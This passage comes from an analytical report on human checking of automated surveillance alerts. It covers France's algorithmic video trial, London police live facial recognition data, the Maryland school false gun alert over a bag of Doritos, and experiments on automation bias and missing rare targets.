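Public opinion was favourable but poorly informed. In a survey of 1,005 people for the committee, 81% supported AI cameras that spot risky situations without recognising individuals, but only one in five said they knew exactly what the trial was. Asked about priorities for public safety, 38% chose more police on the streets and 18% chose AI video. The posters at the test sites were often too small to notice. During the Olympics, only 32 people visited SNCF's web page about the trial.

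The Sénat, the upper house of the French parliament, found the results too limited and patchy to justify either making the system permanent or abandoning it, and saw several arguments for continuing the trial. This is a fair reading of the evidence on detection, but a longer trial will settle little unless someone also counts the events the system misses.

### The law since the Games

The trial was due to end on 31 March 2025. Parliament first tried to extend it through a law on transport security, but the Constitutional Council ruled in April that the extension was unrelated to the original bill, as La Quadrature du Net (2025) noted in a later submission to the council. Parliament then extended the trial to the end of 2027.

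In 2026, the government asked for three more years, partly to cover the 2030 Winter Olympics in the Alps. Public Sénat's *Loi « RIPOST »* reports that in the Senate debate that May, Senator Marie-Pierre de la Gontrie said the software did not work for crowd movements or weapons and was uneven for abandoned objects. The interior minister, Laurent Nuñez, called it indispensable and said it only helped human operators who had many screens to watch. De la Gontrie's criticisms are close to the committee's findings, although weapon detection had improved in Cannes. Nuñez's description of the software's role is also accurate, but it doesn't address her point about how well the software works.

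In June, a group of Socialist deputies cited the evaluation in *Amendement N°CL318* (Vicot, Saulignac and colleagues, 2026), which proposed deleting the extension. The law committee of the lower house adopted the amendment, but the extension returned in the final text. On 14 August 2026, the Constitutional Council upheld nearly all of the new law, known as RIPOST, according to *France : le Conseil constitutionnel valide l'essentiel du projet de loi RIPOST* (Başhoruz, 2026).

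The trial can now run until the end of 2030 and is no longer limited to events. La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026), an opponent's summary, says that the authorities may also use the software around public buildings and places with a particular risk of terrorism or serious violence. They can authorise this use for up to three months at a time and renew it for as long as the threat lasts, which could make it almost permanent at some sites. The transport minister has named the Gare du Nord, airports and Marseille's main station as possible locations. In September, La Quadrature du Net did not know whether the evaluation committee would continue.

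Outside this trial, French authorities have little legal basis for using such software in public places. In its *Nice* ruling, the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, considered cameras that automatically detected illegally parked cars outside schools. It held that the law permits video surveillance there but does not mention automated analysis, and that this omission does not authorise it. The 2023 law covers security cameras and drones but does not mention ground robots. By the same reasoning, a French police force would probably need new legislation before using a patrol robot to analyse a crowd.

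## British police and live facial recognition at large events

Few alerts in the French trial led anyone to act, but British police regularly stop people in crowds because of alerts from live facial recognition. London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) began testing it in 2016, and its use since then has produced one of the longest public records of officers acting on machine alerts after a human check. The software looks for particular people, whatever they are doing, and its cameras are mounted on vans or poles rather than robots. But the reviewer faces much the same problem as with an alert from a patrol robot, because the person in the picture is usually walking away while the reviewer decides.

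Before each deployment, the police compile a watchlist of photographs. The software converts every passing face into a numerical template and scores its similarity to each face on the list. If a score reaches a set threshold, a reviewer, usually in a van, gets an alert with both pictures. In principle, nearby officers stop the person and check their identity only if the reviewer finds the match credible.

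The early results were poor. At the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff, South Wales Police received 2,470 alerts, and 2,297 of them (93%) were wrong. The force partly blamed low-quality pictures on its watchlist.

### What happened to 42 alerts

The best evidence on the human check comes from the *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (Fussey and Murray, 2019). Fussey, Murray and their team watched six Met deployments from the control room and the street between June 2018 and February 2019. None was at a mass event, though one covered Leicester Square in the crowded week before Christmas.

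The software raised 46 alerts. The researchers excluded three from before the officers were ready and one repeat, which left 42:

| Deployment | Alerts | Rejected by reviewers | Lost in the crowd | Stopped, match wrong | Stopped, match right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratford 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Stratford 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Soho 1 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Soho 2 | 9 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
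| Romford 1 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Romford 2 | 15 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Total | 42 | 16 | 4 | 14 | 8 |

Officers thus treated 26 alerts as credible and stopped 22 people, 14 of whom were not the person on the watchlist.

The check did some good, as 36% of the stops were verifiably correct, compared with only 19% of the alerts. But reviewers were supposed to accept a match only if it was more likely right than wrong ("on the balance of probability"). If they had judged well by that standard, most of the stops should have confirmed the match. Excluding five stops that officers on the street decided on themselves barely changes the result (6 of 17 were correct).

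The reviewers were also far too trusting at first. They accepted the first seven alerts, six of which were wrong, and did not reject one until midway through the third deployment. After that they rejected 16 of 35, some because of obvious mismatches such as the wrong sex. Nobody checked the identities of the people they let go, so some may have been on the watchlist.

### The presumption to intervene

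Fussey and Murray concluded that officers worked with a "presumption to intervene". When the reviewers in the van disagreed about a match, it became their practice to have the person stopped. To gain time, they sometimes radioed a description to officers on the street while still deliberating. Those officers tried to stop the person every time, even if the reviewers then rejected the match.

At Romford, officers on the street had handheld devices that showed each alert at the same time as the control room received it. The Met intended this partly as a second check, but the street officers never rejected a decision to make a stop and often overruled decisions not to stop someone.

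A second reviewer prevents wrong stops only if both reviewers must approve a stop. For example, if two reviewers each independently approve half of the false alerts, a quarter of the false alerts lead to a stop when both must approve, and three quarters do when either approval is enough.

In five cases on the last day at Romford, street officers decided whether to act on a match, and they were wrong in three. One of those they stopped was a 14-year-old in school uniform. Five plainclothes officers surrounded him and led him by the wrists into a side street, and he was visibly distressed. The control room later judged the match not credible.

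However, the other two stops led to the arrest of wanted people. In one of them, in Soho, an officer ran out after a man while his colleagues in the van were concluding that the match was probably wrong. It was the only match verified as correct that day. Careful reviewers can make mistakes, but an officer who chased every alert that day would mostly have stopped the wrong people.

Automation bias may explain part of this pattern. At two early briefings, officers heard that the technology was "100% effective" at spotting people on the list and "very accurate". But an officer who waits may lose a suspect permanently, while a wrong stop has little consequence for the officer, so someone with no particular trust in the software might also act without waiting. Researchers cannot separate these explanations by observation alone, which is one reason to run laboratory experiments.

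Where officers stood also affected how long reviewers had to check an alert. At Stratford, officers were so close to the cameras that a person would pass them within seconds of an alert. Positioning them further away gave reviewers more time but made it easier to lose people. When the handheld devices failed on the coldest day of the winter, reviewers had to describe a woman in a black coat with a fur hood, a description that could fit many people. South Wales Police had the same problem at rugby internationals, where much of the crowd wore red jerseys.

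### The present record

The false alert rate has since fallen sharply. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* reports 962 arrests following deployments in the year to September 2025. The cameras scanned more than three million faces in that period and raised ten false alerts, according to The Straits Times' *On London’s streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty*. These are the latest annual figures, since the Met had not published a 2026 edition by early November, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*. A later Met statement, *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*, gives 12 false alerts for "last year", possibly because the force counted a different 12 months.

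If each arrest followed a separate correct alert, at most about 1% of alerts were false. But the improvement does not show that the human check got better. Thames Gazette's *Live Facial Recognition Use to be expanded in London* reports that officers spoke briefly to six of the ten people wrongly flagged and did not stop the other four. None of the ten was arrested. Ten cases are too few to estimate reliably how often a false alert leads to a conversation with the police.

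Eight of the ten people falsely flagged were black, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. The likelihood of this happening by chance depends on how many of the scanned faces belonged to black people. If every face was equally likely to cause a false alert, at least eight of the ten would be black about 5% of the time if half the scanned faces belonged to black people, and less than 0.2% of the time if 30% did. The watchlist also matters, because black passers-by are more likely to resemble someone on it if it includes many black people.

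Notting Hill Carnival is the largest test of live facial recognition in a real crowd. According to police figures reported by the Arabic-language news site Arab48 (2026), the technology produced 214 alerts and led to 121 of the 636 arrests at the 2026 carnival. In 2025 it led to 61 arrests. Police had previously concentrated the cameras on the approach roads, but in 2026 they also used them inside the carnival area, so the increase does not necessarily mean the software had improved.

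The figures do not include false alerts, but a rough upper estimate is about 14. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) says that police at the carnival stopped 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching their conditions. If each person triggered one alert, the 121 arrests and the other 79 sex offenders would account for 200 of the 214 alerts. The remaining 14 or so may have been false or may have concerned people whom officers lost or had no reason to arrest.

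At Manchester's Caribbean Carnival in August 2026, live facial recognition raised 34 alerts, which led to 11 arrests. Biometric Update's *UK police widen live facial recognition deployments despite opposition* quotes the police as saying that none was a misidentification. The police admit to one misidentification in more than a million scans, of a woman at the Manchester Marathon.

These are the forces' own figures, and they don't show how carefully reviewers worked. Britain's data protection regulator audited the Met's live system and rated it "reasonable", but found that the force did not refresh staff training or officially record who had completed it, according to Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition*.

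### Algorithm, threshold and watchlist

Police forces now use newer algorithms, which are better at telling similar faces apart. The match threshold also has a large effect, as Fussey and Murray's records of the Soho and Romford deployments show. The threshold was then 0.55, on a scale from 0 to 1. All nine wrong stops came from scores of 0.60 or below, while six of the eight correct matches scored 0.61 or more. A threshold of 0.61 would therefore have prevented every wrong stop but missed two people. The sample is tiny, and a threshold chosen after the event always looks better than it will in future, but raising the threshold does mean accepting more missed matches in return for fewer wrong stops.

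A longer watchlist produces more false alerts, because every extra face is another possible false match. The Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police tested their software with the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute. In results from 2023, at a threshold of 0.6, the software gave a false alert for about one in 60,000 passers-by with a list of 1,000 people, and about one in 6,000 with a list of 10,000. It recognised 89% of the volunteers on the list. At lower thresholds, it wrongly flagged black people more often than others.

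The Met's watchlist now has about 17,000 people, yet only about one in 300,000 faces scanned triggers a false alert. That suggests a stricter threshold, better software or both. The arrest figures cannot show how many wanted people walked past unnoticed.

Ben Russell, the national police lead on facial recognition, wants a national watchlist of serious offenders. In LBC's *Top Met cop says national facial recognition 'watchlist' would be vital*, he gives the example of a football match between a London team and a Manchester team, where the police would want data on wanted people from both cities but not from Devon. Limiting the data this way is sensible for accuracy as well as privacy.

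### Why a tiny error rate can mean many wrong stops

Thompson (2019), in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*, reports that the Met criticised Fussey and Murray's findings. Their headline error rate of 81% counted every alert that officers had not verified as correct, including the 16 they rejected. The Met preferred to divide errors by all the faces scanned, which gave an error rate of about 0.1%. Both figures can describe the same trial. The Met's figure is closer to the risk of a false alert for a person in the crowd, but it is nearly useless to an officer deciding whether to stop somebody, because almost all the faces it includes never caused an alert.

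Here too, the share of alerts that are false depends on the base rate, meaning how many of the people scanned are wanted. At one false alert per 300,000 faces, scanning 600,000 would produce two false alerts. They would make up 2% of all alerts if the software also correctly flagged 98 wanted people, but half if it correctly flagged only two. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) describes a police trial on London's railways, away from any mass event, that scanned more than 500,000 faces and produced one false match and no arrests directly from facial recognition. Its error rate per face was lower than the Met's.

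A correct match can also lead to a pointless stop. At Romford, the software correctly recognised a man on an out-of-date watchlist, and officers stopped him although he was no longer wanted. The software also correctly matched the 79 sex offenders whom police stopped at Notting Hill without finding a breach. The police may consider those checks worthwhile, but a count of misidentifications would not include them.

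### Bridges and Shaun Thompson

The most important British ruling is *Bridges* (2020). Ed Bridges believed that South Wales Police had scanned his face while he was Christmas shopping and at a peaceful protest against the arms trade, according to a chapter published by the AI Now Institute (2023). He lost at first, but the Court of Appeal ruled in his favour on three of his five grounds.

The court held that the force's rules left individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. This flaw also made the force's data protection assessment inadequate. The court also held that the force had breached equality law because it had never taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer would not release details of the software's training data.

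South Wales Police argued that people checked every match before anyone acted. The court did not accept this as a substitute for testing the software, partly because people also make mistakes when they identify faces. The court's reasoning is sound because a reviewer who sees one alert at a time cannot notice that the software flags one group too often. The court did not find that the software was biased, and it rejected the argument that its use had been disproportionate.

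A later challenge to the Met failed. In February 2024, officers stopped Shaun Thompson, a community worker who campaigns against knife crime, near London Bridge after a false match. He says they kept demanding his fingerprints after he showed them identity documents. He and Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, took the Met to court, and in April 2026 the court found its use of the technology lawful. The ruling is not evidence that officers check alerts well. Arab48 reports that Big Brother Watch has supported an attempt to appeal.

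The following month, the Met used live facial recognition at a protest for the first time, during an anti-immigration march in central London.

### Will the new law cover behaviour?

The British government plans a law on police use of "biometrics, facial recognition and similar technologies". Its December 2025 consultation asked whether the law should include "inferential" technologies. Computer Weekly reports that these could include emotion detection, which might help police spot behaviour linked to crime. *Government consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement* (Oswald, McCartney and colleagues, 2026) argues that the law should cover software that infers criminal intent or detects anti-social behaviour from a distance.

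The government responded to the consultation on 4 November 2026. The introduction to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) promises rules for "emerging biometric and overt surveillance technologies" and a new oversight body, but does not mention behaviour or emotion. A robot that flags fights could well count as overt surveillance, but it is not yet certain that the law will cover it. The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) calls it essential that Parliament can add technologies later, and cites video analytics as a reason. As of mid-November, the government had not yet introduced the bill that is meant to contain the framework.

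Some of the proposed safeguards would suit behaviour detection. Police technologies would need independent testing for bias by age, gender and race, and the oversight body could seek a court injunction against a force that broke the rules. EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) adds that systems should rest on sound science, a requirement emotion detection might not meet. The proposed limit on where police may use facial recognition is harder to apply to behaviour detection. Police would have to believe wanted people could be in the area, but almost any large crowd could contain somebody who might start a fight.

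### Checking an alert without a photograph

Reviewers of a face match can compare two pictures, and an officer can settle most doubts with an identity document or a fingerprint scanner. These checks also allowed Fussey and Murray to count 14 wrong matches. Reviewers of an alert about "suspicious behaviour" have no second picture or document to check it against. If officers stop a man who has been standing near a gate and find nothing, the software may have been wrong, or he may have changed his mind, so the police could defend almost any such alert afterwards.

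Alerts about a fall or an abandoned bag are easier to verify because somebody can go and look. But the scene may have changed by the time an officer arrives, so the reviewer needs the video from before the alert.

Behaviour alerts would probably bring the same pressure to act early and the same difficulty in describing one fan among thousands in matching shirts. A patrol robot could help by keeping the person in view while the reviewer decides, as long as officers understand that a message to watch somebody is not an instruction to stop them. Fussey and Murray found that the Met's radio messages did not make this distinction clear enough.

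What officers find during a stop can also make a mistaken alert seem correct. In Soho, the software matched a man to the wrong person on the watchlist, but he was wanted for something else and officers arrested him. The researchers correctly counted the match as false. If the alert had been for suspicious behaviour, the same arrest would have looked like proof that he had been acting suspiciously.

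During the Romford deployments, officers also used a crude form of behaviour detection. They pursued two people who ran down a side street after passing the signs about facial recognition, and searched another who had avoided the van. They arrested all three for drug offences. But many people avoid cameras to protect their privacy, and the arrests don't show how many people who do so have done anything wrong.

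## The cancelled gun alert at a Maryland school

On 20 October 2025, software issued a gun alert based on an image from a fixed camera outside Kenwood High School, near Baltimore, where four teenagers were waiting for a lift home after football practice. Reviewers at the school district correctly dismissed the alert in two minutes, but the police still came and handcuffed a 16-year-old at gunpoint. Although the case involved neither a robot nor a mass event, a patrol robot's alert could go wrong in the same way, because the failure came after the review.

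### Nineteen minutes

Most of the times below come from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025). The dispatch time comes from IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police*, which summarises a complaint the four students filed in court on 17 November 2026. No court has yet ruled on the students' allegations.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
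| 7:04 pm | School staff and police receive an alert about an object that Taki Allen, 16, is holding |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two school safety officials and a police sergeant review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer (a police officer assigned to the school), who calls the local precinct |
| 7:21 | The police dispatch officers |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives |

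The object was a bag of Doritos. Allen told The Baltimore Banner that he had finished eating and put the bag in his pocket a few minutes before the police arrived. They pointed guns at him, handcuffed him, searched him and found the bag.

Accounts differ on how police treated his friends. According to the complaint, at least six police cars came, and officers handcuffed and searched all four students. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* reports that police detained all four but searched only one. The students allege that as the police left, one officer thanked them for not running away, because "that would have been a real problem".

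### Fifteen recipients

The district bought the software, Omnilert Gun Detect, in 2023. According to the district's statement, trained safety staff validate or cancel each alert and notify the police only if they validate it. Other staff also receive alerts and cancellations, but only "for awareness purposes".

The Baltimore Banner reported in November 2025 that Maryland's inspector general for education, who investigated the incident, found that 15 people had received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police department. According to the complaint, the district had set the system to notify administrators and police as soon as Omnilert's monitoring team approved an alert. The police department therefore received the alert before the district had decided to report it to them.

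For everyone except the reviewers, this was closer to having a human on the loop, because they had the picture and the location, and only a timely cancellation could keep them from calling for help.

Omnilert says that everyone who received the alert was notified of the cancellation. But the principal told investigators that she noticed it only after watching the video, trying to contact safety staff and speaking to the police, who told her they had cleared the school grounds. She had opened the alert from a text message, followed the link to the video and paused it to enlarge the picture. The inspector general found that when viewing the video on a phone, a user who zoomed in on the student's hand could overlook the cancellation.

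The Banner doesn't report when she tried to contact the safety staff. If it was before 7:17, she tried the right people first, and reaching them would probably have prevented the police response.

Overwork does not explain what happened. In WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*, the students' lawyer Lon Engel says the software produces 12 false positives a day in the county. The district says it has over 7,000 cameras, while the inspector general says 9,500. Even with 7,000, each camera would average one false alert about every 19 months. Twelve alerts a day is also far fewer than in Cannes, where there was an alarm every 30 seconds.

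But a long distribution list can make a rare mistake happen regularly. Suppose each of those 12 alerts goes to 15 people, and a recipient misses the cancellation and calls the police only once in 100,000 notifications. With 180 notifications a day, this would happen about every 18 months. Removing ten people from the list would cut the risk by two thirds without any change to the software.

Charles County, another Maryland district that uses Omnilert, sends alerts only to its security team. "Principals are not security experts," its safety director, Jason Stoddard, told the Banner. He also said that his district had had no false positives, but he seems not to count toy weapons, since he described contacting parents whose children had been playing with them. His team can ask a principal to identify a student, but the principal doesn't have to decide whether to involve the police.

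### From "possible object" to "person with a weapon"

According to the complaint, the software reported with 90% confidence an object that resembled a firearm. The inspector general found that fewer than 1% of the thousands of alerts since 2023 had required contacting the police. Unless most of those alerts had much lower scores, a score of 90% did not mean a 90% chance of a gun.

An employee on Omnilert's monitoring team then looked at the image. The company told the Banner that because the image closely resembled a gun, "it was verified and forwarded" to the district. The employee had verified only a resemblance, but someone who receives a "verified" gun alert may well think a person has confirmed a gun. The Monitoring Association's standard is similarly ambiguous because it lets analytics "confirm" a weapon.

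The district's reviewers corrected the mistake by 7:06. The students allege that the principal took a screenshot of the alert and sent it to the school resource officer, who forwarded it to the police. People who had only the screenshot could not see that the alert had been cancelled, though anyone who reopened the original might have.

The principal seems to have expressed some doubt. *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, UA.News' summary of an Ars Technica article, reports that she wrote in her message that the object "might not" be a weapon. According to the complaint, the resource officer texted her after the search that it had been a bag of chips, and she replied, "Bwahahaha, thanks for checking". The joking is hard to excuse, but the reply also suggests that she thought she had asked someone to check.

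The officers who arrived at 7:23 were responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon". The original alert was about an object that might be a weapon, but this report left out the doubt and described a person as suspicious. Nobody is known to have seen Allen do anything suspicious. The published accounts do not give the resource officer's words to the precinct, so it is unclear who changed the description. Whoever did may have been trying to explain why help was needed, since a definite weapon is a stronger reason to send officers than a possible one.

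Every step also made the report look better supported than it was. A dispatcher who hears from a police officer, who heard from a principal, may think two people have seen a gun when both were relying on the same camera image.

The responding officers may have had a chance to notice the mistake. Kelleher reports in *AI mistook a bag of chips for a gun* that, according to Len Kamdang of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students, all the officers had photographs of Allen holding the bag. The students allege that the officers did not look at the picture before drawing their guns. Looking might not have helped much, since Omnilert's spokesman said that most people would think the bag looked like a gun even if they knew it was not one. Police showed Allen the image, and he said, "It looked like a bag of chips." The reviewers' quick decision supports Allen,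 but they may also have watched the short video that came with the alert.

One of the police department's own sergeants was among the three people who cancelled the alert, and he did so 15 minutes before the department dispatched the officers. A call to him would have given the department better information than a picture and shown that there was no gun.

### Who was at fault

At first, the district defended the software and the principal. The superintendent, Myriam Rogers, said in CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school* that the program "did what it was supposed to do", which was to raise an alert for people to check. She added that people had to verify a threat before the police could respond. At Kenwood, however, the police responded after people had ruled out the threat.

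A district spokeswoman first said that the principal had followed protocol by telling the resource officer. Three days after the incident, she clarified that administrators were expected to work directly with the central security office. The principal's mistake that Monday evening is not surprising, since the spokeswoman also got the rule wrong at first.

It is uncertain whether the principal had learned the rule. District staff told the inspector general that principals were trained in person before the system went live, but provided no attendance records, so investigators could not verify this. UA.News reports that, according to the inspector general, this principal had received no training.

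Engel says the principal "overrides the cancellation", which would be fair if she had known about it, but the district and the inspector general both say she had not. Clearer limits on a principal's authority would help if she had knowingly overruled the reviewers, but a principal who never saw their decision needs a better way of receiving it.

*Students sue Baltimore County schools* (Griffith, 2026) reports that the students also allege officials used the technology "with no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts", but this claim is too strong. In a statement published by the legal organisation Public Justice (2025) the week after the incident, civil rights groups acknowledged that the safety staff had ruled out the alert and, following protocol, had not called the police. The protocol worked for the people who knew it, but the others on the list did not have to follow it.

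Omnilert's tone has changed. In 2025 it told CBS News that its involvement ended when the alert was marked as resolved, and that the system "operated as designed". In November 2026 it apologised to the students and told WMAR-2 News that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". The company is right, but its own product displayed the cancellation in a way that a worried user could miss.

Omnilert also defends alerting people to anything that could be a firearm, arguing that missing a real gun would be the worst outcome. A student injured by a gunman at Antioch High School in Tennessee in January 2025 is suing the company, alleging that its software failed to detect the handgun, according to NewsChannel 5.

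The county police said that their officers had "responded appropriately and proportionally based on the information provided at the time". That may be a reasonable defence of the officers on the spot, who believed they were approaching an armed person, but it is a weaker defence of the department, whose sergeant had already cancelled the alert. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, rejects even the defence of the officers. He told the Banner that there had been no threat to justify pointing eight guns at a 16-year-old. A month later, Allen was in therapy and avoided the benches where the police had found him.

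### The hand, the bag and racial bias

Omnilert blamed the false alert on the lighting, the colouring of the bag and the way Allen was holding it. But the inspector general wrote that the software had not detected the bag as a threat, and that the perceived threat came from the position and angle of Allen's hand. Allen described his grip as "two hands and one finger out" (Ha, 2025, *High school’s AI security system confuses Doritos bag for a possible firearm*).

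Both explanations include how he held the bag. To find out which feature mattered, somebody could alter the image, for example by removing the bag but keeping the hand, and run the software again. Neither explanation, as reported, refers to such a test. The answer matters in practice because students can follow the district's earlier warning not to bring objects that look like weapons to school, but they can hardly avoid holding things at certain angles.

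Allen and his three friends are black, and complaints to the inspector general alleged that the software targets students of colour. The inspector general concluded that the software "did not show any bias", reasoning that it does not use race or gender and focuses on a moving object. Davis disagrees, and he doubts that the principal would have called anyone if the students had been white. Engel says she probably would not have.

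The inspector general's reasoning shows that nobody instructed the software to look for black students, but not that the software is equally accurate for everyone. Software that never receives a person's race can still be less accurate for some skin colours, for example if a dark object is harder to tell apart from a dark hand in poor light. That possibility deserves more attention if the hand caused the alert, as the inspector general believes. A single false alert cannot prove Davis right, and the press accounts of the report mention no comparison of false alerts among black and white students and no test with different people holding the same bag.

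His suspicion about the principal is a separate matter, because even a thorough investigation of the software could not show whether the people who received the alert would have treated white students differently.

### What has changed since

The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts, use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees an alert in the same format, and train school executives and police twice a year. The report also warned that the district loses control over an alert once the police are involved, according to WMAR-2 News.

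The district said it would adopt the recommendations. It retrained all administrators and its police partners in November 2025 and reminded resource officers of the procedures for alerts outside school hours. Training may help, but it relies on every recipient remembering the rule during an apparent emergency. The district has agreed to review the list, but the press accounts do not report whether the list is now shorter.

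In early November 2025, officers responded to another false Omnilert alarm, this time at Parkville High School at 5 pm on a Friday. Students had to move while officers searched the school and found no threat, according to CBS News' *AI gun detection system triggers false alarm at Baltimore County high school*. CBS News does not report whether the district's reviewers had validated the alert, so the cause could have been a mistaken review or a repeat of the Kenwood failure.

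The share of alerts that were false is disputed. WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response* repeats the students' claim that more than 99% of the district's alerts were false positives. The Banner reported that the inspector general found that fewer than 1% required contacting the police. These figures are not quite equivalent, because the remaining alerts could include operational false positives, such as an alert about a police officer's own pistol. Still, most of the alerts were probably false, and the students' figure may be close to correct.

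The students want damages and a court order barring the district from using Omnilert or similar software until it has adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff, according to the Lawyers' Committee's *Omnilert*. A district spokeswoman said in TMZ's *Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up* (2026) that all its schools still use the system. The contract, worth $2.6 million over three years, ends in 2027.

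## Experiments on people who supervise or follow machines

Three reviewers in Baltimore County dismissed a false gun alert within two minutes, yet the Met's reviewers accepted the first seven face matches they received, six of which were wrong. Field cases like these differ in so many ways that researchers can rarely tell from them why one check works and another fails. In an experiment, they can change one condition and keep the rest the same. But most participants are students or paid volunteers, and their task is much simpler than watching a stadium.

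### Missing what is rare

People are worse at finding things that seldom appear. In a 2005 study by Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searching for a target missed 7% of targets when one was present half the time and 30% when one was present 1% of the time, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025).

A reviewer has the same problem if most alerts are false, because the software's precision is also the prevalence of real events among the alerts. Precision was 1.8% at the invented stadium with 50,000 spectators. If the reviewer there missed 30% of the nine correct alerts instead of 7%, about six would reach the dispatcher instead of about eight. Cutting false alerts would therefore save the reviewer time and probably make the reviewer more accurate. The drop in accuracy may be smaller in practice than in Wolfe's experiment, because an alert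 tells the reviewer which camera to look at.

Training does not remove the low-prevalence effect. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, cite studies showing it in radiologists and American airport screeners. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* gives miss rates of up to 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. Rarity alone cannot explain these rates, since a well-hidden weapon is hard to find even when weapons are common.

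People are even more likely to miss rare targets that are vaguely defined. In an experiment in *How did I miss that?*, 12 people searched for specific objects and, at the same time, for anything in a given category. When category targets were rarer than specific ones, people missed 37.5% of the category targets but only 5% of the specific objects. The gap disappeared when category targets were four times as common as specific ones. An operator watching for "unusual behaviour" is looking for a target that is both rare and vague.

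Most of these experiments use still pictures, but *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* examines the same effect in moving displays, which are closer to live video. Targets are also often rarer in real searches than in the laboratory. In North American breast screening, there are three or four cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

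Psychologists disagree about why people miss rare targets more often. A common explanation is that people who expect to find nothing stop searching sooner. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested whether mind wandering was responsible in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. Sixty people each searched 1,420 screens for a letter T among Ls, with a T on either 10% or 50% of the screens. After one in four screens, the program asked whether they had been thinking about something else. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the increase in misses when Ts were rare. The researchers measured mind wandering but did not induce it, so something else, such as tiredness, might have caused both the wandering and the misses. If mind wandering is the cause, shorter shifts and more varied work should help.

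Becker and colleagues list several remedies that have failed: making people wait before they answer, filming them, and showing them which parts of the picture they have not looked at. Adding a second searcher has given mixed results. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* supports the two remedies in its title, but a control room could hardly mislead its staff with false feedback for long.

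Becker and colleagues had more success with test cases. They asked 102 students to look for a T that appeared on one screen in ten. In one part of the experiment, they added 50 test screens on which the program revealed the right answer afterwards. The students then found more of the Ts on the ordinary screens, with hardly any false alarms. When students had to look for both a T and an O, the test cases helped more with whichever letter appeared in them more often.

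Airports already do something similar by inserting fictitious weapons into X-ray images of luggage. Event organisers could also help reviewers find rare events by staging incidents like those the French committee wanted, such as abandoned bags. But practising on bags would do little to help a reviewer recognise a crush, so the tests have to cover every kind of event that matters. The organiser must also make sure that no dispatcher mistakes a test alert for a real one.

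### Trusting the machine too much

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person acts on a machine's wrong advice without checking it, or despite evidence against it. In an omission error, a person misses an event because the machine did not report it.

In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment on both supervising and following machines. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes how 80 students used a simple flight simulator. They kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map, and pressed a button when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a waypoint. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned this half that the aid could be wrong, but said that the gauges and map were always right.

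The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions. Students followed an average of 3.92 of them (65%), although they could have caught each mistake by checking the gauges or map. Nearly a quarter of the students followed all six.

The students thought the aid announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%, so unquestioning trust in it does not explain their errors. Those who said the aid let them hand off responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

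The students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 events in 100, compared with 84 for the others, so taking it away would have increased the total number of mistakes. But the total is a poor measure for security work, because finding ten more abandoned bags does not make up for missing a fire.

Skitka's team then tested several remedies on 144 students, 48 working alone and the rest in pairs. The researchers told some students that they could check the aid's instructions and others that they must, and taught a third group about automation bias. According to Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, teaching people about the bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors, and pairs did no better than individuals. The training probably helped only with commission errors because a wrong alert gives people something to check, whereas nothing prompts them to look when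 the machine gives no alert. Pairs may have done no better partly because the "co-pilots" also had to solve arithmetic problems, though a second person in a control room usually has other work too.

Professionals make these errors as well. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had pilots who were used to automated cockpits fly airline-style scenarios. Telling pilots they were accountable made no significant difference, but those who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. Conscientious pilots may simply be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. Pilots also tended to "remember" expected signals that had not appeared. An officer's honest memory of seeing a weapon on the screen is therefore weak evidence unless it can be checked against saved video.

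Medical decision-support software is a closer parallel to a patrol robot's alerts. In a 2023 experiment, wrong suggestions from such software made radiologists less accurate at reading mammograms, whatever their level of experience.

A reviewer at a stadium might do better than Skitka's students, because someone whose only job is to review alerts has more time than a student who is also steering. But the reviewer might also do worse, because the students could check the aid against gauges that were always right, while a reviewer checking an alert about a fight has only an ambiguous picture.

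### When most alerts are false

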